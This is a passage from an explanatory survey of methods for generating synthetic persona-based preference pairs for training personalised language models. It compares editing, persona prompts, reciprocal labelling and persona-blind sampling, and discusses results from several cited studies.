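- **Judged samples**: Llama wrote both answers, and GPT-4 Turbo picked the better one.
- **Unmatched**: Llama wrote the rejected answer, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen one from scratch.

They then trained Llama on each set with several methods and tested it on two versions of a benchmark of hard questions with known answers. The table gives the average change in score during training, in percentage points, first for the June 2024 version of the benchmark and then for the August version. Overlap is the percentage of all distinct tokens in the two answers that appear in both.

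| Pairs | Overlap | Change with DPO | Change with the best method for that set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | 43% | −1.7, +2.8 | +2.9, +4.4 |
| Judged samples | 39% | +0.6, +2.7 | +1.6, +3.1 |
| Unmatched | 24% | −6.9, −4.4 | +0.5, +2.7 |

Training on the unmatched pairs with DPO made the model worse because the chosen answers differed from the rejected ones in too many ways. A stronger model had written every chosen answer, and imitating those answers was the best method for that set, so their quality was not the problem.

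Revision gave the best results overall, but only with a different loss. DPO requires the chosen answer to gain on the rejected one, and a model can achieve this by making both less likely, as long as the rejected answer falls further. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues replaced DPO with a loss that handles the two answers separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

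As before, $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has multiplied an answer's probability. The first term falls only when the chosen answer becomes more likely, and the second only when the rejected answer becomes less likely. This loss suits revisions that are better than what the model would write itself. With plain DPO, revision did no better than judged samples, so matched content may not be enough when editing answers.

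Editing also avoids the need to sample varied answers. Two samples from one model often contain the same advice in different words, and Tang and colleagues found in early tests that simple sampling methods barely changed the content of the answers. Castricato and colleagues also worried that the strongest models, which had already been through preference tuning, might express only a narrow range of views. With editing, the variety comes from the persona. The default answer still limits that variety, because a rewrite that keeps most of its content will rarely propose a completely different kind of trip.

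*PERSONA* uses no judgements to label its pairs, while Wen and colleagues used up to six for each reader and explanation. Their simulated reader chose among four candidate explanations in four different orders, and they accepted a choice only if it came up at least three times. The reader then compared that choice with the original explanation in both orders. Repeating the judgements made the choices more stable. A choice made from a single ordering stayed the same after another reshuffle only 59% of the time, compared with 71% under the three-out-of-four rule.

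### The default answer always loses

Automatically labeling the edited answer as preferred means that the default answer is rejected in every pair. Some of *PERSONA*'s 1,586 personas must be close enough to the "representative" user that the default would suit them on some questions, but the dataset cannot record this. A model trained on it gets only examples in which the answer should change. The label also provides little information about the persona, since a model can fit these pairs by moving away from the default for everyone.

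Wen and colleagues compared this design with one in which the original does not appear. GPT-5.6 Sol first rewrote each fact-checking explanation in four fixed styles: direct, led by the evidence, led by the reasoning, and in plain language. It did this without seeing a persona, so the method combines editing with persona-blind generation. The simulated reader then chose the style that suited it. Wen and colleagues used these choices to build two kinds of pair:

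- **Chosen against original**: the reader's preferred rewrite is the chosen answer and the original explanation is the rejected one, as in *PERSONA*.
- **Reciprocal**: two readers prefer different rewrites of the same explanation. The same two texts enter the data twice, with opposite labels.

For the travel question, a reciprocal pair would mark the train answer as chosen for the nurse and the tent answer as chosen for the student. Even if one answer were better written, it would be chosen in one record and rejected in the other, so its quality couldn't explain both labels.

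Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate the preferred rewrites, then trained it further on either pairs with the original or reciprocal pairs. They scored the model by the share of its rewrites that stayed faithful to the evidence and beat the original in both orders. Imitation alone scored 77.3%. Further training on pairs with the original lowered this to 74.5%, while reciprocal pairs raised it to 78.9%. The drop is surprising because pairs with the original should teach the model to beat the original, which is part of what the score measures.

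The differences are small, and the same model chose the training data and judged the preferences. The reciprocal training also included an extra loss term that makes the chosen answer more likely, which may explain some of its advantage. Still, training on pairs against the default did not help, even on the measure that should have favoured them.

Reciprocal pairs are also harder to obtain. Two readers must choose different texts, and each must prefer their own choice when comparing the two directly in both orders. *PERSONA* could supply the texts, because each question in its larger pool has rewrites for dozens of personas. But someone would have to judge those texts, so the labels would no longer come automatically from the editing.

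### Length, polish and the stronger writer

A rewrite can differ from its draft in ways that nobody asked for. In *RATE*, a study of what affects reward models' scores, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to change one property of a text, such as whether its tone was positive or negative, and leave everything else alone. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos as well. When a second rewrite reversed the change, the texts did not return to their original reward scores, so the rewriting must have altered something else.

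Length is the easiest of these side effects to measure and probably one of the most important. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human judges' choices seemed to depend more on which answer was longer than on how much longer it was, although the longer answers may also have contained more useful analysis. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that Llama's answers grew by an average of 966 characters after DPO on their revised pairs, and they suggest telling the reviser not to add length. *PERSONA*'s prompts require the rewrite to be shorter, which creates the opposite bias. If GPT-4 followed this instruction, the chosen answer is the shorter one in every pair, and a model can improve its score on the test pairs just by learning to be brief.

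Later projects try to limit the effect of such differences in other ways. *VaPR* (2025), a dataset for models that answer questions about images, uses targeted edits and keeps the chosen and rejected answers similar in style and length, even when they are long. Wen and colleagues adjust the loss instead, by dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens:

$$s_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

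This stops a long answer from having a larger effect on the loss merely because it has more tokens, but if the chosen answers are always short, the model can still learn that pattern.

Reber and colleagues corrected their measurements by comparing each rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that both texts had been through the same process. This method could also work for persona data, though they did not try it. For the travel question, GPT-4 would adapt the default answer for the nurse, then adapt the result back for a general reader, and this last version would become the rejected answer. Any corrected typos or added polish would then appear in both answers. The correction depends on rewriting having the same side effects in both directions, and it would fail under *PERSONA*'s length rule, because the second rewrite would have to be shorter still.

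GPT-4 wrote both answers in every *PERSONA* pair, so the data are not on-policy for a smaller model, however closely the two answers match. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues make one of the two answers on-policy by having the model in training write the draft. After their first round of training, Wen and colleagues take both answers from their small model. It writes several new rewrites for each reader, the simulated reader compares them, and the model trains on the results. This raised its score from 78.9% to 83.8%, but the share of rewrites that stayed faithful to the evidence fell from 95.4% to 93.3%.

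## How are pairs written by putting the persona in the prompt?

A builder can also do without a draft. The model receives the persona $p$ together with the question $x$ and writes an answer for that person from scratch:

$$y_w \sim \pi(y \mid x, p)$$

A persona prompt produces only the chosen answer, so the builder needs another source for the rejected one. (With editing, the original draft serves as the rejected answer.) The rejected answer could be neutral, take the opposite side, be written for somebody else, or come from a real person. The choice matters because DPO learns from the difference between the two answers.

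### Preferences before personas

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, used this method before any of the persona datasets described so far existed. Their prompts contained no personas, just six short preferences in three opposed pairs:

| Dimension | Preference | Opposite preference |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A primary school pupil could follow it | Only a PhD student in the field could follow it |
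| Informativeness | Concise | Complete, with all the background |
| Style | Friendly and funny | Unfriendly |

Each simulated user has one preference on each dimension, so there are eight kinds of user. For each training pair, Tulu, a 30-billion-parameter model, wrote two answers to the same prompt under the same preference. GPT-4 then picked the answer that better met that preference.

Both answers in such a pair are positive, meaning they are written to satisfy the same preference. If the preference is for brevity, both are short. Jang and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on these pairs was less robust during reinforcement learning, perhaps because its training data had no answers that completely missed the preference. They added a neutral answer and a negative one, then trained the reward model on four comparisons for each prompt: the better positive answer over the other,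 a positive answer over the neutral one, a positive answer over the negative one, and the neutral answer over the negative one.

Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum*, ranked answers in a similar way. They used personas only to generate medical, financial and legal questions. A model then wrote three answers to each question: one as an expert, one in general terms, and one that was evasive. Training favoured the expert answer over the general one and the general one over the evasive one. Because the expert answers tended to be the longest, the researchers told the model to vary the length at random. Otherwise, a model could have learned to prefer length over expertise.

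### What a model learns from each rejected answer

Suppose a persona prompt gives the retired nurse her answer about off-season trains and hotels with lifts. The builder could reject the default answer, with its budget flights and hostels, or the answer about campsites and overnight coaches that suits the student. To compare these options, it helps to split the reward into two parts:

$$r(p, x, y) = q(x, y) + f(p, x, y)$$

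Here $q$ is how good the answer is for any reader, and $f$ is how much better or worse it is for this persona. The scores below are invented on the assumption that an answer written for a particular person tends to be more concrete than the default, and that most readers like concreteness.

| Answer | Quality for anyone, $q$ | Fit for the nurse, $f$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains and hotels with lifts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
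| Default answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Campsites and coaches | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The train answer scores 3 points higher than the default answer, but one of those points is for being more concrete, which has nothing to do with the nurse. A model trained on many such pairs can reduce its loss partly by writing more concrete answers for everyone. The train answer scores 4 points higher than the campsite answer, all of them for fit, so the model has to connect the advice to her difficulty in walking.

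The campsite pair has a different weakness. An untuned model that knows the nurse has difficulty walking would probably never suggest camping, so making that answer less likely changes little. The model is more likely to offer something close to the default answer, which isn't in the campsite pair. Training on the default pair makes the model's usual answer less likely, while training on the campsite pair teaches it what kind of answer suits this person. Jang and colleagues' four comparisons include both kinds of pair. The neutral answer also wins in some of their pairs, which never happens in *PERSONA*. For the nurse, for example, the default answer would beat the campsites.

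Both pairs also lose the main advantage of editing, since their two answers share less text than a draft and its rewrite.

### Neutral answers and inferred profiles

A builder who has records of a user's behaviour can get the persona from those. In *Personalize Your LLM*, subtitled "Fake it then Align it", Zhang and colleagues start from a user's past film tags, product ratings or tweets and generate pairs in four steps:

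1. They turn each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and keep the records that stand out most along the main directions in which the embeddings vary.
2. A model reads these records and describes the user's tastes.
3. The same model describes how it would answer if it disregarded the user.
4. The model answers each new question twice, once following each description.

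In one example, the model has to tag a film. It chooses "action" when following the user's profile and "crime" when following the neutral one, so "action" becomes the personalised half of the pair. Zhang and colleagues discard pairs with identical answers, which makes sense because the model can't learn from such pairs how a profile should change its answer.

Nobody checks whether the user would have chosen "action". If the model misreads the records, the error carries over into every pair for that user. The neutral prompt also contains the user's records, with an instruction to ignore them, so the neutral answer may still reflect them. A builder could avoid this by leaving the records out.

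Zhang and colleagues use the pairs to find two directions in the model's internal representations, rather than for DPO. One direction is associated with the personalised answers, and the other separates the neutral answers from them. While the model is answering, they strengthen the personalised direction and remove the neutral one. On film tagging, an unchanged 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was right 19.8% of the time. Strengthening the personalised direction raised this to 35.6%, and also removing the neutral direction raised it to 39.6%. Having a neutral answer to compare against therefore helped, but much less than strengthening the personalised direction did.

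In this paragraph only, "persona" means the character of the assistant, not a description of a user. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used the same technique to give three small open models 11 personas, including humorous, loving and malicious ones. Each persona was described in about ten first-person statements, such as one about being willing to tease the user gently. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with these statements in its instructions, and the small model answered the same prompts without them. GLM's answers became the chosen ones, and the small model's became the rejected ones. After DPO, the small model wrote further training text by describing itself and conversing with a copy of itself. The training mostly changed the manner of the answers. When someone asked where to buy steroids, all the versions of Llama shown in the paper still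 declined to help, but the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone. Because the chosen and rejected answers came from different models, the small model may also have learned some of GLM's habits that are unrelated to the persona.

### Arguing the other side

For *PLURAL*, Agarwal and colleagues generated pairs in which the rejected answer takes a different stance from the respondent's. They did this in two stages. In the first, the model turned a respondent's survey answers into five scenarios and wrote a preferred and a rejected answer for each. It wrote all five in a single call, which encourages variety.

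The instructions required the model to write a preferred answer arguing for the view the respondent had chosen in the survey and a dispreferred answer arguing for a view they had not chosen. The instructions also suggested framing the dispreferred answer positively, as advice on what to do rather than what to avoid. Otherwise, the dispreferred answer could easily have been a weak or grudging version of the opposing view, and a model trained on the pairs could have learned to spot the weakness without learning anything about values.

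These answers were too terse to resemble an assistant's, so the second stage expanded them. The expansion prompt contained only the question, the position to defend and an instruction to make a convincing case, without the profile or the survey answers. Using the same prompt for both answers should have kept them similar in length and tone. The three outside models that Agarwal and colleagues chose from at random were GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2.

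The expansion prompt left traces in some answers. In one published example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety. The preferred answer advises against it, "based on the position you've shared", although the worker hasn't shared one and the phrase refers to the position in the expansion prompt. Such phrases probably do little harm in training, because the rejected answers went through the same prompt and should contain them about as often. Both answers in a pair also argue one side, so the pairs don't directly train the model to be more opinionated.

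To test whether the contrast preserved the respondents' values, Agarwal and colleagues computed embeddings of the preferred and dispreferred answers and subtracted one from the other. This removes much of what the two answers share, such as the setting. They averaged the differences for each of 500 respondents from five countries and trained a simple classifier to guess the country. It was right 78.0% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a classifier that used the survey answers and 20% for chance. Two rounds of model writing therefore preserved most of the information that distinguishes the countries. The test can't show whether a respondent would like the answer that reflects their view.

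A pair changes the model more when the respondent's view is further from the model's default. If the respondent believes that men have more right to a job than women, the dispreferred answer is probably close to what an assistant would say anyway, so training on the pair moves the model away from its default. The pair mostly reinforces what the model already does if the respondent believes in equal rights, because the preferred answer is then close to the default.

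### One pair of answers, opposite labels

Wen and colleagues made reciprocal pairs by finding two readers who preferred different rewrites. Gallego (2025) builds them directly in *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*. A model receives a task, a target score and a rubric, which is a written scoring guide for some quality such as unconventional style. The model writes an answer meant to earn the target score. It also condenses the rubric and target score into a two- or three-sentence instruction, which is all that the model being trained receives.

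For a film review, the instruction for an extremely high score asks for fragmented, illogical text full of unexpected connections. The instruction for a low score asks for clear and conventional prose. Gallego uses the two reviews twice:

| Instruction | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Be fragmented and illogical | Strange review | Conventional review |
| Be clear and conventional | Conventional review | Strange review |

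A model that ignores the instruction ranks the two answers the same way in both records, so it gets one record wrong. Its average loss is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per record, the same as guessing. If the rejected answer were neutral, the model could reach a much lower loss by learning what the chosen answers have in common.

The method works only if the writer can hit the target. Gallego had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score the answers out of 100, and these were the averages:

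| Target in the prompt | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None (the task alone) | 80.1 | 71.0 |
| Low score | 14.1 | 23.1 |
| Extremely high score | 96.3 | 97.9 |

Both writers separated the two levels clearly. In the top row, the default answers scored much closer to the high end than to the low end, which makes neutral answers a problem as the rejected half of a pair. If the default answer had been rejected each time, the contrast for DeepSeek-R1 would have been about 16 points for people who wanted a high score and 66 for people who wanted a low one. Personas with tastes close to the default would get the weakest training signal, whereas a reciprocal pair has the same contrast in both directions.

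Gallego's instructions describe a style, not a person, but the method would extend easily to personas. A model would write one answer for the nurse and one for the student, and the builder would use both answers twice, labeling each as preferred for its own persona and rejected for the other. These labels would be less reliable than Gallego's. When the instruction is to write conventionally, the more conventional review is the better one, but a description of the nurse isn't enough to determine which answer she would prefer. If both people asked how to get a refund on a cancelled train, they might well prefer the same answer, and one of the two labels would be wrong. Wen and colleagues avoided this by keeping a pair only if each reader preferred the version written for them.

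### Profiles built from value and personality scales

Dey, Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *GRAVITY*, also reuse the same texts with opposite labels, but they write them for all users at once. Their aim was to personalise book descriptions for 400 Amazon reviewers, 100 each from the United States, Brazil, Japan and India. A profile has four parts:

- **Demographics**: age group, gender and country. A classifier guesses age or gender if the user hasn't given it.
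- **Interests**: genres that make up at least 10% of the user's reviews.
- **Values**: the user's position on 150 statements, 130 of them based on the World Values Survey and the rest on two theories of values, by Geert Hofstede and Shalom Schwartz. GPT-4o reads the user's reviews and demographics and decides whether the user supports each statement, opposes it or is neutral.
- **Personality**: high or low on each of the Big Five traits, which a classifier predicts from the reviews.

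For each value statement, GPT-4o wrote three pairs of short scenarios, 450 in all. One scenario in each pair illustrates the statement and the other contradicts it. In a pair for "Leisure time is important in life", Maria switches off her laptop and goes for a walk with friends, while John skips his hobbies to finish more projects. If a user supports the statement, Maria's scenario is the chosen text and John's is the rejected one. If the user opposes it, the labels are swapped, and if the user is neutral, the pair is not used.

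The personality pairs work the same way, using 300 questions from two existing datasets. Each question has an answer for each end of a trait. For interests, the chosen text is either a favourite genre or the description of a book in that genre, and the rejected text comes from one of the genres least like it. Each user ends up with about 1,000 pairs. GPT-4o wrote the 450 scenario pairs once for all 400 users, whereas *PLURAL* requires new text for every respondent.

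The drawback of this efficient method is that most of the texts don't answer anyone's question. The personality pairs are also based on the assumption that people want to read what they would say themselves. In one example, a stranger offers to help someone who looks lost, and the low-agreeableness reply is a request to be left alone. In the data, this is the chosen reply for a disagreeable user, but a person who is curt with strangers may still want a polite assistant. When Dey and colleagues removed the agreeableness pairs, the tuned model's results hardly changed, while removing the pairs for openness or extraversion made them significantly worse.

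Opposite labels cancel out accidental differences only when users disagree. If nearly everyone thinks leisure is important, Maria's text is nearly always the chosen one, and the model may also learn to favour its warmer tone. The scenarios may also contain errors. In the published examples, the scenarios for a statement about wives who earn more than their husbands are copied from a different statement and are about trusting foreign colleagues. If the mistake is in the data and not just in the table of examples, the labels for those pairs are meaningless.

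The profiles are also a source of error, since book reviews give little evidence about whether someone thinks religion is always right when it conflicts with science. In a separate study, Dey and colleagues asked 120 people for their positions on ten statements and had GPT-4o predict the rest. Participants agreed with 84% of the predictions they saw. This is encouraging, but GPT-4o worked from people's stated values, which are much better evidence than book reviews. People may also tend to accept predictions they are shown.

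Dey and colleagues compared *GRAVITY* with a simpler use of persona prompts, in which GPT-4o wrote one suitable and one unsuitable book description from the user's demographics alone. A GPT-4o judge playing the user preferred the tuned model's description to the original 82.5% of the time when the model was tuned on *GRAVITY*'s pairs, and 79.0% of the time when it was tuned on the simpler ones. For most users, the simpler dataset had about a tenth as many pairs, so *GRAVITY*'s small advantage may come from the larger amount of data rather than the richer profiles.

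### Real text on one side of the pair

When a user has already written something, the builder can use that text as the chosen answer. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried this with book reviews and other writing in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, using some of each user's earlier texts in place of a persona. For the book reviews, they compared using other users' reviews as the rejected text with using reviews written by a model.

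The table gives the results for five ways of using the pairs. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the model's review shares with the one the user wrote, and METEOR also gives credit for related words. Higher scores are better for both.

| Method | ROUGE-1, other users' text | ROUGE-1, model's text | METEOR, other users' text | METEOR, model's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.360 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.314 |
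| CoPE | 0.333 | 0.341 | 0.273 | 0.311 |
| DICE | 0.302 | 0.339 | 0.245 | 0.242 |
| Utility gap | 0.377 | 0.383 | 0.339 | 0.301 |
| Gated utility gap | 0.375 | 0.386 | 0.344 | 0.299 |

CoPE and DICE are earlier methods that select pairs using the model's own probabilities, and the last two rows are Jin and colleagues' methods. The table gives only mixed support for their conclusion that model-written text can replace real reviews. Four of the five methods score higher on ROUGE-1 with model-written text, but four of the five score higher on METEOR with real text. Plain DPO, which most builders of persona data use, scored higher with real text on both measures.

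Authorship may explain the result for plain DPO. If a person wrote every chosen review and a model wrote every rejected one, the model being trained can tell them apart by learning what human writing looks like, without learning anything about this user. It can't do that when another person wrote the rejected reviews.

Jin and colleagues also trained models on scientific abstracts, product reviews and news headlines, with the user's own text as the chosen answer and a sample from the base model as the rejected one. The models had already learned to imitate users' texts, and plain DPO made them worse on all three tasks. On abstracts, ROUGE-1 fell from 0.367 to 0.249. ROUGE-1 rose only on book reviews, from 0.308 to 0.332.

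Their solution is to take both answers from the model and choose the pair more carefully. The model writes ten candidates for each prompt, and they look for the pair $(y_a, y_b)$ with the highest value of

$$\sigma(-\hat z_{ab})\,\big(q(y_a) - q(y_b)\big)$$

In this formula, $q$ is a candidate's word overlap with the user's real text, so the second factor is large when $y_a$ is much closer to that text than $y_b$. $\hat z_{ab}$ estimates how strongly the model already favours $y_a$, and the first factor shrinks towards zero when that preference is already strong. The method therefore avoids rejected answers so bad that the model has nothing left to learn from them. The method raised ROUGE-1 on abstracts to 0.448. Builders of persona data can't use it directly, because a described person hasn't written a real answer to compare with. They would need a persona judge to supply $q$.

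### What to put in the prompt

The chosen answer depends on what the prompt contains and on how the model uses it. Castricato and colleagues tested several options on 700 questions and 1,000 of *PERSONA*'s personas. A critic model decided whether each answer still needed revision to suit the persona in a subtle way, and answers that needed none counted as successes.

Without the persona, models succeeded about 5% of the time, whatever their size. One possible explanation is that default answers suit few people, but a critic looking for signs of personalization may also reject default answers that would satisfy a real person.

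Next, Castricato and colleagues gave the models the persona and had them reason step by step before answering (chain of thought). They report that this made the results worse, often much worse, but the caption to their chart states the opposite, so this result is less certain than their text suggests. They suspected that the models were reciting the persona in their reasoning and then repeating it in their answers. To check, they had GPT-4o look for unsubtle answers among 3,000 question-and-answer pairs. It found 36% with chain of thought and 33% without, a difference too small to explain the drop. The bigger concern for a builder is that about a third of the answers were unsubtle either way.

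For every model tested, the best method was to have the model summarise the relevant parts of the persona before answering the question. Most details in a *PERSONA* profile are irrelevant to any given question. For the nurse's travel question, a good summary would keep her difficulty in walking and leave out her political party. The summaries most often left out age and lifestyle. That may be reasonable for the contentious questions in *PERSONA*, but for the travel question it could remove the student's love of camping. This method relies on the model to judge what is relevant as well as to write the answer.

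A generally stronger model won't necessarily write better persona data. When models could make up to 16 attempts at each answer, Llama 3 70B succeeded more often than any OpenAI model in the test, and GPT-4o was among the worst.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the chain-of-thought result is the most likely to be out of date, because many newer models are trained to reason before they answer. Gallego's two writer models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are of this kind. They followed detailed style instructions closely, though Gallego didn't test them without the reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues' more recent comparison with PersonaHub suggests that the source of the details matters as well as their relevance.

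## How can varied answers be produced without showing the model a persona?

In persona-blind generation, the persona $p$ affects the label but not the text. For the question about cheap travel in Europe, a model writes several answers without knowing about the nurse or the student, and a persona judge then picks one for each of them:

$$y_1, \dots, y_k \sim \pi(y \mid x), \qquad y_w = \text{the judge's choice for } p \text{ among } y_1, \dots, y_k$$

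The label is informative about the nurse only if the candidate answers differ in ways that matter to her. If every answer recommends budget flights and hostels, the judge can only choose between wordings.

### Why repeated sampling gives near-copies

The simplest way to get several answers is to ask the same question several times. A language model draws each token (a word or part of one) at random from a set of probabilities, so the answers will not be identical. The builder can add randomness by raising the temperature $T$, which sets the probability of token $i$ to

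$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the model's raw score for that token. At a low temperature, the model nearly always writes the highest-scoring token. A higher temperature gives the others a better chance. But this randomness works on one token at a time, so it may turn "book early" into "plan ahead" without changing the advice.

Singh and colleagues measured how little it helps. They took 100 questions from *FSPO*, produced ten answers to each, and converted every answer into an embedding $e$. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

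$$s(y_i, y_j) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_j \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Answers to the same question share a topic, so even conflicting advice will score well above 0.

| How the answers were produced | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| One small Llama model, temperature 0.3 | 0.96 |
| Same model, temperature 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Same model, a random persona in each prompt | 0.81 |
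| Same model, a different viewpoint in each prompt | 0.78 |
| Several models, a different viewpoint in each prompt | 0.71 |

More than tripling the temperature reduced the similarity between answers by only 0.02, while asking for different content reduced it by 0.13 or more. Viewpoints worked slightly better than personas. Singh and colleagues had started with persona prompts, but the first ones had so little detail that the answers were similar.

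The last row is harder to interpret because the additional models, which included Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B, each have their own habits of phrasing and layout. An embedding can reflect those habits as well as the advice, so some of the drop from 0.78 to 0.71 may come from differences that a user wouldn't care about. The larger models also make the data less on-policy for the 3-billion-parameter model that Singh and colleagues train.

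### Listing viewpoints first

In the viewpoint method, the model first lists several viewpoints on a question, then answers the question once for each viewpoint, without seeing the others. For a question about learning to cook, the viewpoints might be watching videos, following a recipe book and taking a class. Singh and colleagues expect the videos to suit younger people who are comfortable with technology, and the class to suit people with time and money.

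Their published examples include almost the same question as the one about cheap travel in Europe, with these five viewpoints:

- a student backpacker who wants the lowest transport and accommodation costs
- a digital nomad who has to fit travel around work
- a family looking for cheap activities for children
- an environmentally conscious traveller who prefers slow travel and local places to stay
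- a luxury traveller who wants to save money without losing comfort

The backpacker's answer serves the student well, although it may recommend hostels rather than campsites. The nurse would probably have to choose between the slow-travel and comfort answers. Either might recommend trains, but neither viewpoint prompts the model to mention lifts or short walks.

These viewpoints are short personas. The model doesn't see the persona that will judge the answers, but it still writes for an imagined person and may exaggerate that person's needs, as it would with a persona prompt. Other viewpoints in *FSPO* describe the advice instead. For a question about a film for family night, one viewpoint is to choose a little-known independent film over a mainstream one, and another is to choose an educational documentary. These viewpoints don't specify who might like the answer, so they are closer to the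 purpose of persona-blind generation. For the travel question, the equivalent would be "go by train outside the holiday season" or "take a tent".

### Writing fifty answers and keeping four

Tang and colleagues withhold the persona from the answering model in *WikiPersonas* to meet their cold-start requirement. Because the answers aren't written for anyone in particular, they can also be reused for several people. All the celebrities in the diet group share one set of answers to each shared question, and one may prefer an answer that another rejects. This can produce reciprocal pairs without any extra writing.

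The procedure for a question is as follows:

1. Zephyr, the model that wrote the answers, receives the question and a list of topics on which people differ, such as religion, age and diet. It picks the most relevant topic and names up to eight categories of people within it. It does this five times.
2. For each of the five lists, Zephyr writes ten answers. Each answer is for a category drawn at random from the list, which makes 50 answers in all.
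3. A script deletes phrases that reveal the category, such as "For our liberal audience".
4. A general reward model scores the 50 answers, and Tang and colleagues keep 20 with similar scores.
5. They sort the embeddings of those 20 into four clusters and keep one answer from each.

Castricato and colleagues used chain of thought to fit an answer to a known persona, but here the model uses it to find what people might disagree about. The random draw in the second step matters because a model that always lists liberals before conservatives might also choose liberals more often. Tang and colleagues also raised the temperature to 2.0, but sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 80% of the probability.

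For the travel question, one list might divide people by age (students, working adults and retired people) and another by family status (single people, couples and parents). An answer for retired people could well recommend trains and hotels with lifts, so the nurse has a better chance of getting a suitable answer than with a single list of viewpoints.

Zephyr had more information about the personas when it answered shared questions, because Tang and colleagues gave it the dataset's own categories to make sure that the final answers contained the intended contrast. For a question about healthier versions of famous cuisines, they did not tell Zephyr that Halle Berry would be one of the judges' personas. But they did give it the categories vegan, gluten-free, paleo, Mediterranean and ketogenic, and Berry's diet is ketogenic. A company that doesn't know its users would have no such list. There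 are also only four final answers for the five categories, so at least one diet has no answer of its own.

### What the two filters remove

The first filter is meant to stop general quality from deciding the label. If one answer is clear and another is garbled, every persona will choose the clear one, and the pair will reveal nothing about their tastes. Tang and colleagues sort the 50 reward scores from lowest to highest, $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(50)}$, and find the run of 20 with the smallest range:

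$$\min_i \; \big( r_{(i+19)} - r_{(i)} \big)$$

This keeps quality for anyone, $q$, nearly constant, so the judge's choice depends mostly on fit for the persona, $f$.

The drawback is that the narrowest run lies wherever the scores are most crowded, which is often near the middle. The best answers can then drop out along with the worst. Suppose the 50 travel answers receive these invented scores:

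| Answers | Number | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled or off the subject | 6 | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Hostels and budget flights | 18 | 3.0 to 3.6 |
| Campsites and overnight coaches | 8 | 3.2 to 3.8 |
| Rented flats for families | 12 | 3.4 to 4.0 |
| Off-season trains and hotels with lifts | 6 | 4.6 to 5.0 |

The 20 answers with the closest scores fall between 3.0 and 4.0. The filter discards the garbled answers, but also all six train answers, which scored well because they were more specific. The nurse must now choose between hostels, campsites and family flats.

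The reward model also can't measure $q$ separately from $f$. It was trained on pooled judgements, so an answer may score well because it suits most people rather than because it is clearer or more accurate. An answer about short walks and lifts could score too low to be kept, since most labellers would not need that advice.

The second filter removes near-copies. It uses k-means clustering to divide the embeddings into four groups, each around its own average point, or centre. From each group, Tang and colleagues keep the answer farthest from the other three centres. This favours distinctive answers over typical ones, and an answer can be distinctive because it is strange. Using the reward model to remove the worst answers before clustering reduces this risk.

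Some flaws still got through. The answer the judge preferred for Halle Berry calls a salad roll with red grapes and rice paper "keto-perfect", although grapes and rice paper are high in carbohydrate. In another example, the rejected answer mentions politicians "in your category", a leftover from the prompt that the script missed. Newer models would make fewer such mistakes than Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023.

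To measure how much the candidate answers divided the personas, Tang and colleagues counted how many personas chose the same answer. With five personas and four answers, the lowest possible average is 1.25 personas per chosen answer. The average was 1.50 for questions about professions, 1.61 for sports and 2.00 for family status. But five personas choosing at random would average about 1.7, so a low figure can come from arbitrary choices as well as from real differences in taste. The average for family status is above that random level, which shows that personas often agreed on those questions.

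The method is also wasteful, since it discards 46 of every 50 answers. Generating and filtering the answers took about 11 days on a single graphics processor, with generation taking two-thirds of that time. That is practical with a small model, but a large one would need far more computing.

### Asking for all the answers at once

An approach that needs fewer resources is to have the model write a few different answers in a single reply. Zhang and colleagues tested this on differences in values in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced the Community Alignment dataset. In their example, a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, collecting more labels won't reveal this difference.

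Zhang and colleagues used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and diversity. They asked 21 models everyday questions and sampled four answers per question from each model. On average across the models, at least one of the four answers expressed traditional values for only 15% of questions, and survival values for 30%.

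Their remedy is a prompt that asks one model for four responses that "represent diverse values". It doesn't name any values. The difference from repeated sampling is that the model writes each answer with the earlier ones in view:

$$y_j \sim \pi(y \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) \quad \text{instead of} \quad y_j \sim \pi(y \mid x)$$

Once the model has written a secular answer, it is less likely to write another. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the method negatively correlated sampling. It raised the share of questions with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

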